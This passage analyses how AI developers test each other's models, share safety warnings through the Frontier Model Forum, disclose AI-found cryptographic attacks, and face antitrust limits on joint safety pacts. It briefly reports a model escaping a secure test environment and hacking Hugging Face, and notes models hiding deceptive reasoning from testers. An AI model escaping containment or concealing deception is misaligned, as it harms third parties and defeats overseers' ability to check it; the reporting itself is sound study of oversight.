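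This is a bigger problem for a rival than for the owner. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it had no direct way to count how often they suspected a test. Access to the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI found that o3 usually stated openly when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception when it deceived. A tester who searched both models' reasoning for admissions would have caught o3 more often than Opus 4.

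Each company wrote the public report on its rival's models, and the two exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings. This was sensible given the trouble with graders and tools, but it also gave each company a chance to ask for changes to the report on its own models, and outsiders cannot tell whether either did. The reports came out about seven weeks after the testing, by which time OpenAI could cite improvements in GPT-5 and Anthropic could cite improvements in Claude Opus 4.1.

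OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run and thought that common testing software would make them easier. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, that this kind of collaboration was becoming more important. Anthropic was less keen to repeat the exercise. Bowman and colleagues expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of its safety work, because such tests take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They saw more promise in publishing test materials for anyone to use.

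### From a cut-off to a draft contract

Relations between the companies worsened before the reports were published. Wired reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools, in violation of terms that forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

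That exception kept further cross-tests possible, but it left Anthropic to decide which tests qualified. A developer might use the same programming tasks to check a rival's model for dangerous abilities or to find out how far behind its own product is. A contract could define the permitted tests and give each side a right to run them, so that access would no longer depend on relations between the companies.

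The Information reported on 21 September 2026, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, that the companies had discussed such a contract before OpenAI's security incidents of that year. *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, added that the contract would be legally binding and would exclude unreleased models, in addition to the terms already described (API access and no data retention).

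The same summary shows how the timing got confused. Its text says the companies and their lawyers discussed the agreement "earlier this year", but its headline says they are in talks now. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI And Anthropic Negotiate Deal To Stress Test Each Other's AI Systems* and Rai also described ongoing negotiations. The present tense would have seemed natural that month, because OpenAI had said only a week earlier that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

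AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* was more careful. It attributed the story to one person with direct knowledge of the talks and said it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the deal before the incidents. In one of these, an OpenAI model escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Then, on 24 September, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. His source was The AI Daily Brief, a programme that had summarised the reporting.

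All of these accounts seem to go back to the article in The Information, so they do not corroborate each other. Most likely, the lawyers discussed terms in the first half of 2026 and the talks ended or stalled without a signed agreement. It is much less certain that anyone called them off. Ehsan suggests that legal risk makes such deals unstable, and he may be right, but his theory is about cross-tests in general and is not evidence of why this one failed.

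### The problems in the terms

The reported contract would have allowed much the same access as the pilot. It would have added legal force and a promise not to keep data, which would also have offered some protection against distillation. Safety tests produce plenty of text that a rival could train on. If the tested models wrote half the turns in Anthropic's main set of conversations, they produced around 26,000 replies. Much of this would be poor training material for a commercial product, since it consists of reactions to crimes, delusions and traps. Tests in which a model carries out long programming tasks would probably provide better material, since they are closer to what customers pay for.

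Deleting the data does not prevent distillation if the tester trains on it first, so the contract would need to ban training as well. Deletion also destroys evidence. In the pilot, OpenAI discovered its grader's errors only because researchers could go back and read Claude's answers, and both companies published examples from the other's models. A tester that had deleted everything could not recheck a disputed result, and the only remaining record might belong to the model's owner, which has an interest in the outcome. The companies could let the tester keep its scores and a few agreed examples while a third party holds the full transcripts for a limited time.

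Cross-testing also raises concerns about trade secrets. Ehsan argues that it reveals a model's abilities, safeguards and failures to the company best placed to exploit them. However, a rival can learn much of this about a commercial model as an ordinary customer, unless the owner cuts off its access. Cross-testing adds exposure mainly through the relaxed filters and any private reasoning the owner agrees to show. The tester can give away information too, because its questions pass through the owner's servers and show which dangers it takes seriously and how it looks for them.

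The companies could limit leaks by separating the people who run the tests from those who build products. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, executives at both companies pressed the advisers on their planned stock market listings for insight into the other's plans, and some banks put up similar barriers between the teams working for each company. Such barriers depend on staff respecting them, which would matter less if hardware kept both the tests and the model hidden.

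Elon Musk raised a different problem. Ehsan reports him as saying that if a developer released a model after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". If OpenAI told Anthropic in writing that a new Claude model would help users carry out a certain attack, and Anthropic released it anyway, victims of such an attack could sue and use the warning to show that Anthropic knew of the danger. That knowledge is often much harder to prove than the danger itself. A developer that stays out of cross-testing never receives such a warning, so companies have a reason to wait until their competitors have to join too.

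The threat of liability could also make the tests more effective. Axios makes the general point that liability gives companies a financial incentive to look for risks and build protections before deployment. In the decision model, a written warning raises the expected penalty for ignoring a danger but also makes joining less attractive. If every developer had to take part, none could avoid the legal risk by staying out.

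Mistaken warnings would also cause problems. If OpenAI had relied on its automatic grader, it would have warned Anthropic about acceptable answers. A less scrupulous tester could issue a warning based on weak evidence just before a competitor's launch, knowing that the competitor's lawyers would want to investigate. A contract could require warnings to include examples that the model's owner can reproduce, and give the owner a fixed time to respond in writing. The response would also go on the record, which would help a developer that had good reasons to disagree.

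Excluding unreleased models makes the contract easier to accept but much less valuable. A tester can find a flaw only after customers, and perhaps criminals, have had access to the model. The developer can still repair or withdraw it, and may learn something useful for the next one. But a model can also do damage inside its developer's test environment, before any rival can examine it.

Musk's proposals concern this earlier stage. In July 2026, Fortune reported his suggestion that leading developers get a week or two of early access to each other's new models, with the government stepping in only if a company ignored a security problem. At the All-In Summit in September, he proposed a broader version in which xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies would test one another's models before release. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes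 empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he acknowledged that his rivals had not agreed.

Two weeks would leave little time for testing. Anthropic's side of the pilot took June and early July, even though it tested models that developers had already been using. A tester could prepare its software in advance but would still need time to read transcripts and rule out its own mistakes. Early access would also give competitors advance notice of a product's strengths and approximate launch date.

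Developers have been more willing to show unreleased models to governments than to rivals, because government agencies do not sell competing models and so have less use for what they learn. NIST, the American standards institute, reported that American and British government testers examined OpenAI's o1 and gave the company their findings before the model's release in December 2024. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that by May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new voluntary testing agreements with the American government's testing centre, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with it.

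### Would rivals be honest examiners?

Supporters of cross-tests see rivalry as an advantage. Rivals understand how to build these models and gain from exposing a competitor's mistakes. Musk compared cross-tests to having competitors mark a company's homework instead of letting it mark its own, and thought this would make finding problems far more likely. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", as Ehsan reports. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic.

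But two companies that test each other regularly may have reason to be lenient. If Anthropic publishes a damning report on an OpenAI model, OpenAI could retaliate when it tests the next Claude. The threat of retaliation can make rivals keep an agreement, as in the repeated games above, but it can also make them go easy on each other. Each might then show customers and regulators a favourable report from its rival.

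The two companies can work together when it suits them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington*, Palazzolo and Efrati described an alliance between them while the Trump administration was preparing to finalise its framework for regulating and evaluating AI. Rivalry alone cannot guarantee that the companies won't hide flaws in each other's models, though the alliance is not evidence that they would. If regulators came to rely on such tests, the two leaders could also favour methods that suit their own models and are expensive for smaller companies to apply.

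The pilot gives some reassurance that rivals will report candidly on each other's models. Anthropic publicly reported that OpenAI's models would help plan terrorist attacks, but also that o3 often did as well as its own best models, or better, on most of its tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the Claude models were better than its own at following instructions in the right order of priority. But this was a single round, mostly about models that were soon to be replaced, and no regulator or customer had made approval depend on the results. The companies would be more tempted to go easy on each other if a bad report could delay a launch.

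Including more companies would make it harder for them to trade lenient reviews, especially if testers were assigned at random. Independent assessors would have no models of their own, so a developer couldn't retaliate by testing those models harshly. Publishing the test materials, as Anthropic prefers, would let outsiders repeat a test and check whether the examiner was too lenient, but developers could then train their models to pass it.

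## Sharing warnings about threats and dangerous discoveries

In a cross-test, two companies share findings with each other, but a new jailbreak or an attempt to steal model weights may concern every developer. The Frontier Model Forum runs a private channel for such warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director described the Forum to Congress as an industry-supported non-profit with a policy against lobbying.

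### What the members agreed to share

The members first shared findings they had little reason to keep secret. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had observed, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies. Over about a year, the members' experts and lawyers worked out what else the companies could share and what legal protection they would need. In March 2025, the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed. The agreement covers three categories of information, and sharing each one carries different risks for the sender.

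| Category | Examples | What a report may reveal about its sender |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks; data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in training data | A weakness in its safeguards, which other companies' models may share |
| Threats | Who is trying to steal or manipulate a model, how they go about it and what traces they leave | That someone attacked it, and perhaps how far they got |
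| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; acting without human direction | What its models can do, possibly before their release |

A capability report is usually the most sensitive, because it describes the sender's own work. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have shared the information the agreement covers, but none of its examples is a warning about a dangerous new ability.

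Only member companies could receive reports when the agreement began. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. The Forum keeps the agreement's text, the number of reports and the senders' names confidential. It credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't identify any. Members have used shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use questions in biology and computer security, some of which the Forum considers too sensitive to publish. An annual count of reports in each category would reveal very little about any member but would at least show whether companies use all three categories.

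### Reports about distillation

In April 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that distil their models. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* dates the announcement to 6 April and cites Bloomberg. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* gives a similar account. Neither is a first-hand source, and the Forum did not mention such an exchange in its May brief.

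Meserole discussed distillation at length in his June testimony but did not say that members had exchanged data on it. He asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The companies may therefore have been unsure what they could legally share.

The reports are still plausible. A distillation campaign can involve unauthorised access to a model, which the agreement covers as a threat. The problem also remained serious. In September, the American National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies, according to the NSA's *News & Highlights*. But all three developers lose customers to distillation, so they have a commercial reason to help each other stop it. Even a confirmed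 exchange would therefore be weak evidence that they would share a finding that embarrassed them or delayed a product.

### Tools from computer security

Meserole told Congress that the Forum complements the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) of other industries. An ISAC is a membership organisation for one sector, such as banking or electricity. A bank that suffers an attack sends its centre a description, analysts compare it with other reports, and the centre warns the other members. This is useful because attackers tend to reuse their methods, and banks do not usually compete over who can recognise particular malicious software.

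Senders also need to control how far a warning travels. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders attach to messages. Red restricts a message to the people who received it. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need to know, and a stricter version of amber excludes the clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. The labels have no legal force of their own, and they don't restrict how recipients use the information. A company could respect a red label and still use the information to improve its products. The Forum's list of permitted uses addresses that problem separately.

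A centre can also remove the sender's name before passing a report on. This works well among thousands of banks but less so among six developers. Each recipient knows that one of the other five sent the report, and a quoted answer or an unusual ability may reveal which one.

Fixed deadlines for publication put pressure on recipients who might otherwise ignore a warning. They are part of coordinated disclosure, the computer security norm of telling the manufacturer about a flaw before telling the public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to prepare a fix before publishing the details. This approach suits jailbreaks, but a dangerous ability may have no fix, and publishing the details after 90 days might only help people who want to misuse it.

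The Forum says it has protocols for handling shared information but does not describe them publicly, so it is unclear which of these tools it uses.

### A report from discovery to receipt

Suppose Company A finds that an unreleased model can guide a beginner through laboratory work with a dangerous virus, a task earlier models got wrong. The testers repeat the experiment and ask a biologist whether the instructions would work. These checks might take two weeks, but a premature warning would waste other companies' time and damage A's credibility.

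A's lawyers then decide whether the finding falls under the agreement and whether sharing it would give away a trade secret or create a duty to inform a regulator. The product team may prefer to wait until the model is on sale. If everyone agrees to go ahead, A describes the ability and how it tested for it, leaves out the model's instructions, and marks the report for named recipients only. The Forum forwards it to one person at each of the other companies.

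At Company B, that person arranges a similar test. If B's model has the same ability, B can strengthen its filters before anyone misuses it. If B's model lacks the ability, B has still learned that A is ahead in biology and may be about to release something. B may not exploit this commercially under the permitted-use terms, but its staff will still know it.

B cannot confirm A's claim because it has no access to the model. B could test the model after release, but A will probably have added safeguards by then, and a refusal would not show whether the model ever had the ability. B must either trust A's testing or rely on someone who has seen the evidence.

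### What silence means

Developer A's testers, lawyers or managers could have stopped the report at any point, and the other members could not have told this apart from A finding nothing. Members can infer more from silence when developers usually report what they find.

Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of making a reportable finding in a given quarter. If developers report 70% of their findings, there is a 7% chance that a developer that reports nothing is withholding a finding. If they report only 25%, the chance is 16%, only slightly below the 20% its rivals would have assumed without an agreement. When all five of a developer's partners are silent, the chance that at least one is withholding a finding is 30% at the higher reporting rate and 58% at the lower one, assuming their findings are independent. These numbers are invented, and outsiders have no better ones because nobody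 knows the actual reporting rate.

Members could discourage developers from withholding findings by having a senior employee at each company sign a quarterly statement that it has nothing to report. A developer that withheld a finding would then have to lie, and a former employee or a court case might later expose the lie. The statement would also have to list the tests the company ran, because a developer could otherwise avoid bad news by not looking for it.

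In November 2026, Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, similarly urged AI companies to publish their models' failed attempts to break encryption as well as the successful ones, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*. He argued that people were speculating because they knew so little about how AI performed against widely used systems, and that speculation became front-page news ten days later.

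### Anthropic's papers on encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Much of the internet relies on methods such as RSA, which a large enough quantum computer could break. NIST has therefore published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. Two of these standards use problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

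On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results found by unreleased Claude models. One described a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the two standards. Anthropic said that the attack had no practical consequences for systems in use but lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice on which both standards depend (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security*, 2026). The other three papers raised its confidence in a different kind of lattice. Independent researchers told NPR that an attacker would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

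Anthropic had followed the usual practice of telling experts first. It privately gave its findings to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and sent drafts to the American government. That left two weeks for review before publication.

The papers stayed private during those weeks, but their existence became known. On 27 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming and would not endanger systems in use. Two days later, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis posted a link to the website of the new Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 researchers who advise on how to disclose a cryptographic break and warn those it affects. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks*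 (2026) reported that his post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Weis then explained that the group was independent and that he had not been announcing anything, but many people already suspected that AI had broken everyday encryption.

Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, tried to calm people by writing that the result did not affect major cryptocurrencies. He later asked why Anthropic had left such reassurance to "random folks like me", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). His complaint seems fair, because as soon as the rumours spread, Anthropic could have confirmed that it knew of no practical danger to systems in use, without revealing any of the mathematics. Plans for coordinated disclosure should therefore include a short public statement in case word gets out early.

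### The discovery that companies have not published

On 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and called the threat significant. In a second statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". DT Next's *American tech giants release rare joint statement* quotes both statements. The agencies did not identify the affected systems, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes.

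In *US tech firms urge shift to advanced encryption 'as soon as possible'*, Reuters could not reconcile the two assessments. They may be compatible, because a threat can be serious without being immediate. Spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them years later, so information that must stay secret for a long time is at risk before anyone can break the encryption. But the agencies gave outsiders no way to tell how worried they were.

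Late that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice to adopt the post-quantum standards as soon as possible. Some versions of their statement also listed SpaceX, but the one in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* does not. The companies described no discovery and set no deadlines for themselves. They said only that they were working to help others make the change, and it would be very hard for outsiders to prove that a company was failing to do so.

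Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which protects and delivers a large share of the world's web traffic, said more. He wrote that Cloudflare had been briefed on "a big deal" and could not yet give all the details. He also said the briefing was completely separate from Anthropic's papers, according to IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*. He advised assuming that the danger extended to anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method. But Xataka's *"Hay cosas peores" que romper RSA-2048* points out that he never said anyone had broken RSA and offered no evidence the public could check.

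The Financial Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research or restrict it to small teams. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says the request came before the rumours and followed a different discovery from the one in Anthropic's papers. It also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as calling the discovery new and valid. Sabah's *NSA'dan OpenAI ve Anthropic'e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026) adds that other technology companies knew about it and had asked the government for more detail, but that nobody involved had officially confirmed the account.

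The following table sets out who told whom, in the most likely order. The dates of the confidential exchanges are uncertain.

| When | Who told whom | What they passed on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 16 November | Anthropic told outside cryptographers | Its lattice results | Anthropic and several recipients confirmed it |
| Before 30 November | Anthropic told the American government | Drafts of the lattice papers | Anthropic's statement |
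| By 2 December, possibly weeks earlier | AI companies told the American government | Discoveries affecting some encryption in use | Two government statements, without company names |
| Reportedly before the late-November rumours | The NSA told OpenAI and Anthropic | A request to pause or restrict research | Press reports, unconfirmed |
| 30 November | Anthropic told the public | Four finished papers | The papers themselves |
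| By 2 December | Someone told Cloudflare | A briefing with undisclosed contents | Prince's own account |
| By 4 December | Someone told Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle | Some information, but less than they wanted | Press reports, unconfirmed |
| By 4 December | Someone told British officials | Enough to call the discovery new and valid | A named official, quoted in the press |

Nobody has said publicly which company made the unpublished discovery, whether there was more than one, or whether OpenAI and Anthropic told each other before they told the government. There is also no public sign that they used the Forum's channel. That channel would not have reached some of the companies that most needed a warning, because Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle are not members. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, was not a member either. A group of AI developers is well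 placed to warn its members about attacks on AI models, but when a model discovers a flaw in somebody else's system, the people who can repair it are often outside the group.

If the report about the NSA is accurate, it also shows a drawback of warning a government. The companies disclosed a discovery and were then asked to restrict the research that may have produced it. The NSA's reason was understandable, since a dangerous result is less likely to leak when fewer people work on it. But a developer that expects such a response has less reason to disclose its next discovery promptly, especially if it thinks its rivals will continue the research quietly.

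### Why companies shared, and what recipients could check

Jailbreak warnings suit the Forum because each recipient can use them to protect its own model, and the sender loses little by helping. Developers had a different reason to share weaknesses in encryption. They depend on encryption to protect customer data and their own model weights, but could not repair it themselves. The lattice papers also brought Anthropic publicity by showing what its unreleased models could do. These cases don't show how a developer would handle a finding that threatened its own product launch.

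The quality of the evidence varied just as much. A developer that receives a jailbreak can try it on its own model the same day, and a cryptographer can check a mathematical argument without access to the AI that produced it. The review group judged Anthropic's attack far from practical, and Cloudflare's researchers reached a similar conclusion the next day, as MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports. Several members had received Anthropic's results early, but the group's judgement did not depend on trusting Anthropic, because others could work through the same papers.

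Confirming a dangerous discovery can take longer than making it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had needed about a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of a common encryption standard. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the method was correct. A developer with many such results would have to choose between sending unconfirmed warnings and leaving others exposed while it checked the results.

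The public cannot examine the unpublished discovery. Whitehouse's remark is the best evidence that it is genuine, because he is a named official at an agency with its own cryptographers. But he did not say what they had examined. The American agencies consulted the technology companies in reaching their more reassuring conclusion, so their check was not fully independent.

Cloudflare acted on the warning without being able to explain it. On 3 December, it moved its deadline for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). Its customers cannot check the discovery itself, only whether the company meets its deadline. The decision was relatively easy because Cloudflare had been preparing for the change since 2019 and would have needed it anyway. A developer that cancelled a model release because of a similarly vague warning would lose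 much more if the warning turned out to be wrong.

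## Competition law and agreements on safety

A developer that delays a model because of a safety warning loses less if its rivals delay theirs too, but an agreement to delay could be illegal. Competition law (antitrust in the US) restricts what competitors may arrange with each other, and companies worry about it long before they discuss a slowdown. According to an article in Just Security, in-house lawyers don't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems because they find the law too unclear. Small companies may be even more cautious because they have less money for legal reviews. Some of the evidence for these worries comes from off-the-record remarks by employees, and companies can also use legal risk as a convenient reason to keep quiet.

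### How American and EU law judge an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn some agreements per se, without examining their effects. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers, or limit output for no purpose except to limit it. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this classification would decide the outcome for an agreed slowdown, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers illegal per se.

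Safety is difficult to use as a defence, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, so a defendant cannot argue that competition itself is dangerous. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents courts from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. Developers would have a stronger defence if they argued that their agreement helps competition, for instance by letting customers compare products on the same test.

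Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on production, technical development and investment. If restricting competition is the object, the European Commission does not have to prove any effect. Unlike the American per se rule, however, Article 101 allows an exemption for any agreement that meets four conditions:

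1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The companies have to prove that their agreement meets all four conditions for an exemption under Article 101(3) of the EU treaty. If they fail, the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In the United States, private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

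Under both systems, a violation requires some form of coordination. If Google postpones a model and OpenAI independently decides to do the same, neither has broken these rules, even though customers wait just as long as they would under an agreement.

### Four kinds of safety agreement

Sharing information about vulnerabilities usually carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce American antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to cause concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical details, such as the signature of an attack, and not prices, output or business plans. A report about a jailbreak fits that description well. A warning about what an unreleased model can do is riskier, because competitors also learn what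 product to expect.

Two developers that run a common safety test share its cost and can still make their own decisions about the results. A court would probably judge this arrangement under the rule of reason. The antitrust risk rises if they show each other scores for unreleased models, and rises much further if they agree not to launch any model below a certain score.

A minimum standard can help buyers, but the companies that write it can also use it to exclude a competitor. In the American case *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring opposed a proposal to allow plastic pipes in a widely used safety code. They said plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire. They also recruited people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not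 immune from antitrust law. Under EU guidelines, a standard is less likely to be found to restrict competition if any company can help write it and none has to follow it.

An agreement to delay models is the most open of the four to legal challenge, because it directly limits output. During the delay, customers cannot buy the new model from any participant, and no participant can win customers by releasing first. Under EU competition law, it also limits technical development. Holland & Knight point out that a court would view companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own release timetable.

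One frontier developer has said publicly that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. An article in Lawfare treats such a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the antitrust problem. Setting this condition makes sense for a company that fears falling behind, but a plaintiff could call it an invitation to collude. The companies might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason if the pause were part of a wider joint testing programme and ended when the tests did. No court has yet ruled on such a case.

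### The carmakers who agreed not to clean too well

The European Commission's 2021 decision against BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) shows how lawful technical cooperation can turn into a cartel. The companies' engineers met to develop a system that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by spraying in a urea solution sold as AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

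The Commission had no objection to much of this work. The companies could standardise the tank's filler opening, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop software to control the dose. But between 2009 and 2014 they also agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption. Each company then knew that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

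The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%, a discount later offenders are unlikely to get.

The closest parallel in AI would be developers agreeing to treat a minimum safety standard as a maximum. They could lawfully agree on a set of tests for biological risks, for example, but they would be acting much as the carmakers did if they also assured each other that nobody would test more thoroughly or advertise a safer model.

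In a joint delay, developers would hold back more powerful products to gain time for safety work. This purpose could help them claim the EU exemption, but they would have to prove that the joint delay was indispensable. Their best evidence might be the collective action problem, in which no company is willing to delay alone for fear of losing ground to rivals. They would also have to show that a shorter delay, or one covering fewer models, would not have been enough.

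In a similar case in 1969, the American government accused the country's largest carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust controls to delay introducing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### What protection developers have now

*AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines whether several forms of cooperation between AI developers, including shared red-teaming, incident reports and common standards, comply with EU competition law. It finds tensions with the law but proposes precautions that would make cooperation compatible with it. American law offers some additional protections, though they cover agreed delays poorly.

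| Protection | What it offers | Use for an agreed delay | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research; lower damages if the venture notifies the authorities | Very little | In force |
| Justice Department business review letter | A statement of whether the department intends to sue over a proposed plan | Possible, if the department agreed | Available; none publicly known for a pact between frontier developers |
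| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Antitrust exemption for exchanging information on cyber threats | None | Dependent on repeated renewals |
| Federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors | Explained how the authorities judge joint projects | None | Withdrawn in December 2024 |

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act prevents courts from ruling a joint research venture illegal without weighing its effects on competition. If the venture notifies the authorities, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. The act generally does not protect a promise to limit research that members do outside the venture, and an agreement to slow AI development would require such a promise. The act protects organisations that write standards but not the companies that belong to them, so developers that set up a standards body could still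 face triple damages.

To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before they carry it out. The department can say it does not intend to challenge the plan, but it may still do so later. A favourable letter does not stop a customer or a state government from suing, although a court may find the letter's reasoning persuasive.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection because it is a law, but it applies only to cyber threats. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it briefly that November. In June 2026, Roll Call reported that political objections were still helping to delay a long-term renewal. A draft AI bill would have extended the act to 2035. A developer that relies on the act has to make sure the act is in force on the day the developer shares information.

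Withdrawing the guidelines left another gap. American Action Forum notes that the authorities opened an inquiry into possible new guidance in February 2026. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for clear protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The International Center for Law & Economics wanted to restore the old protection for companies with a combined market share of up to 20% and add a 25% limit for joint research. A pact between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably exceed both limits, so a market-share rule would mainly help smaller developers.

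Companies can also reduce the risk themselves by using a clean team, as they often do when negotiating a merger. The team is a small group of employees or outside specialists that sees the other company's confidential information and passes on only what its own company needs. For a cross-test, the team should exclude anyone who sets prices, launch dates or training budgets. The team could tell managers to repair a safeguard without revealing that a competitor had found the same flaw in a model due out next month. A clean team limits what competitors learn about each other and gives a company evidence of its good intentions, but it does not make an unlawful agreement legal.

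Checking compliance creates a legal risk of its own. A cartel works better when its members can see whether anyone is producing more than agreed, and developers who monitor each other's training runs would gain that ability. An outside assessor could reduce the risk by examining the records and telling the companies only whether each had complied.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development of its most powerful models. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and might need government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to coordinate on safety. He compared such coordination to airlines helping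 each other on safety, according to Claims Journal.

Lehane and Amodei may have been talking about different things. According to the Greek technology site Infocom, Lehane gave no details of the joint work. Amodei was discussing limits on the pace of development. Infocom also mentions lawyers' warnings that coordination between the leading developers could count as restricting output. If the companies were only exchanging test methods, Lehane was probably right. If they were discussing when to train or release models, Amodei had good reason to want a waiver. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

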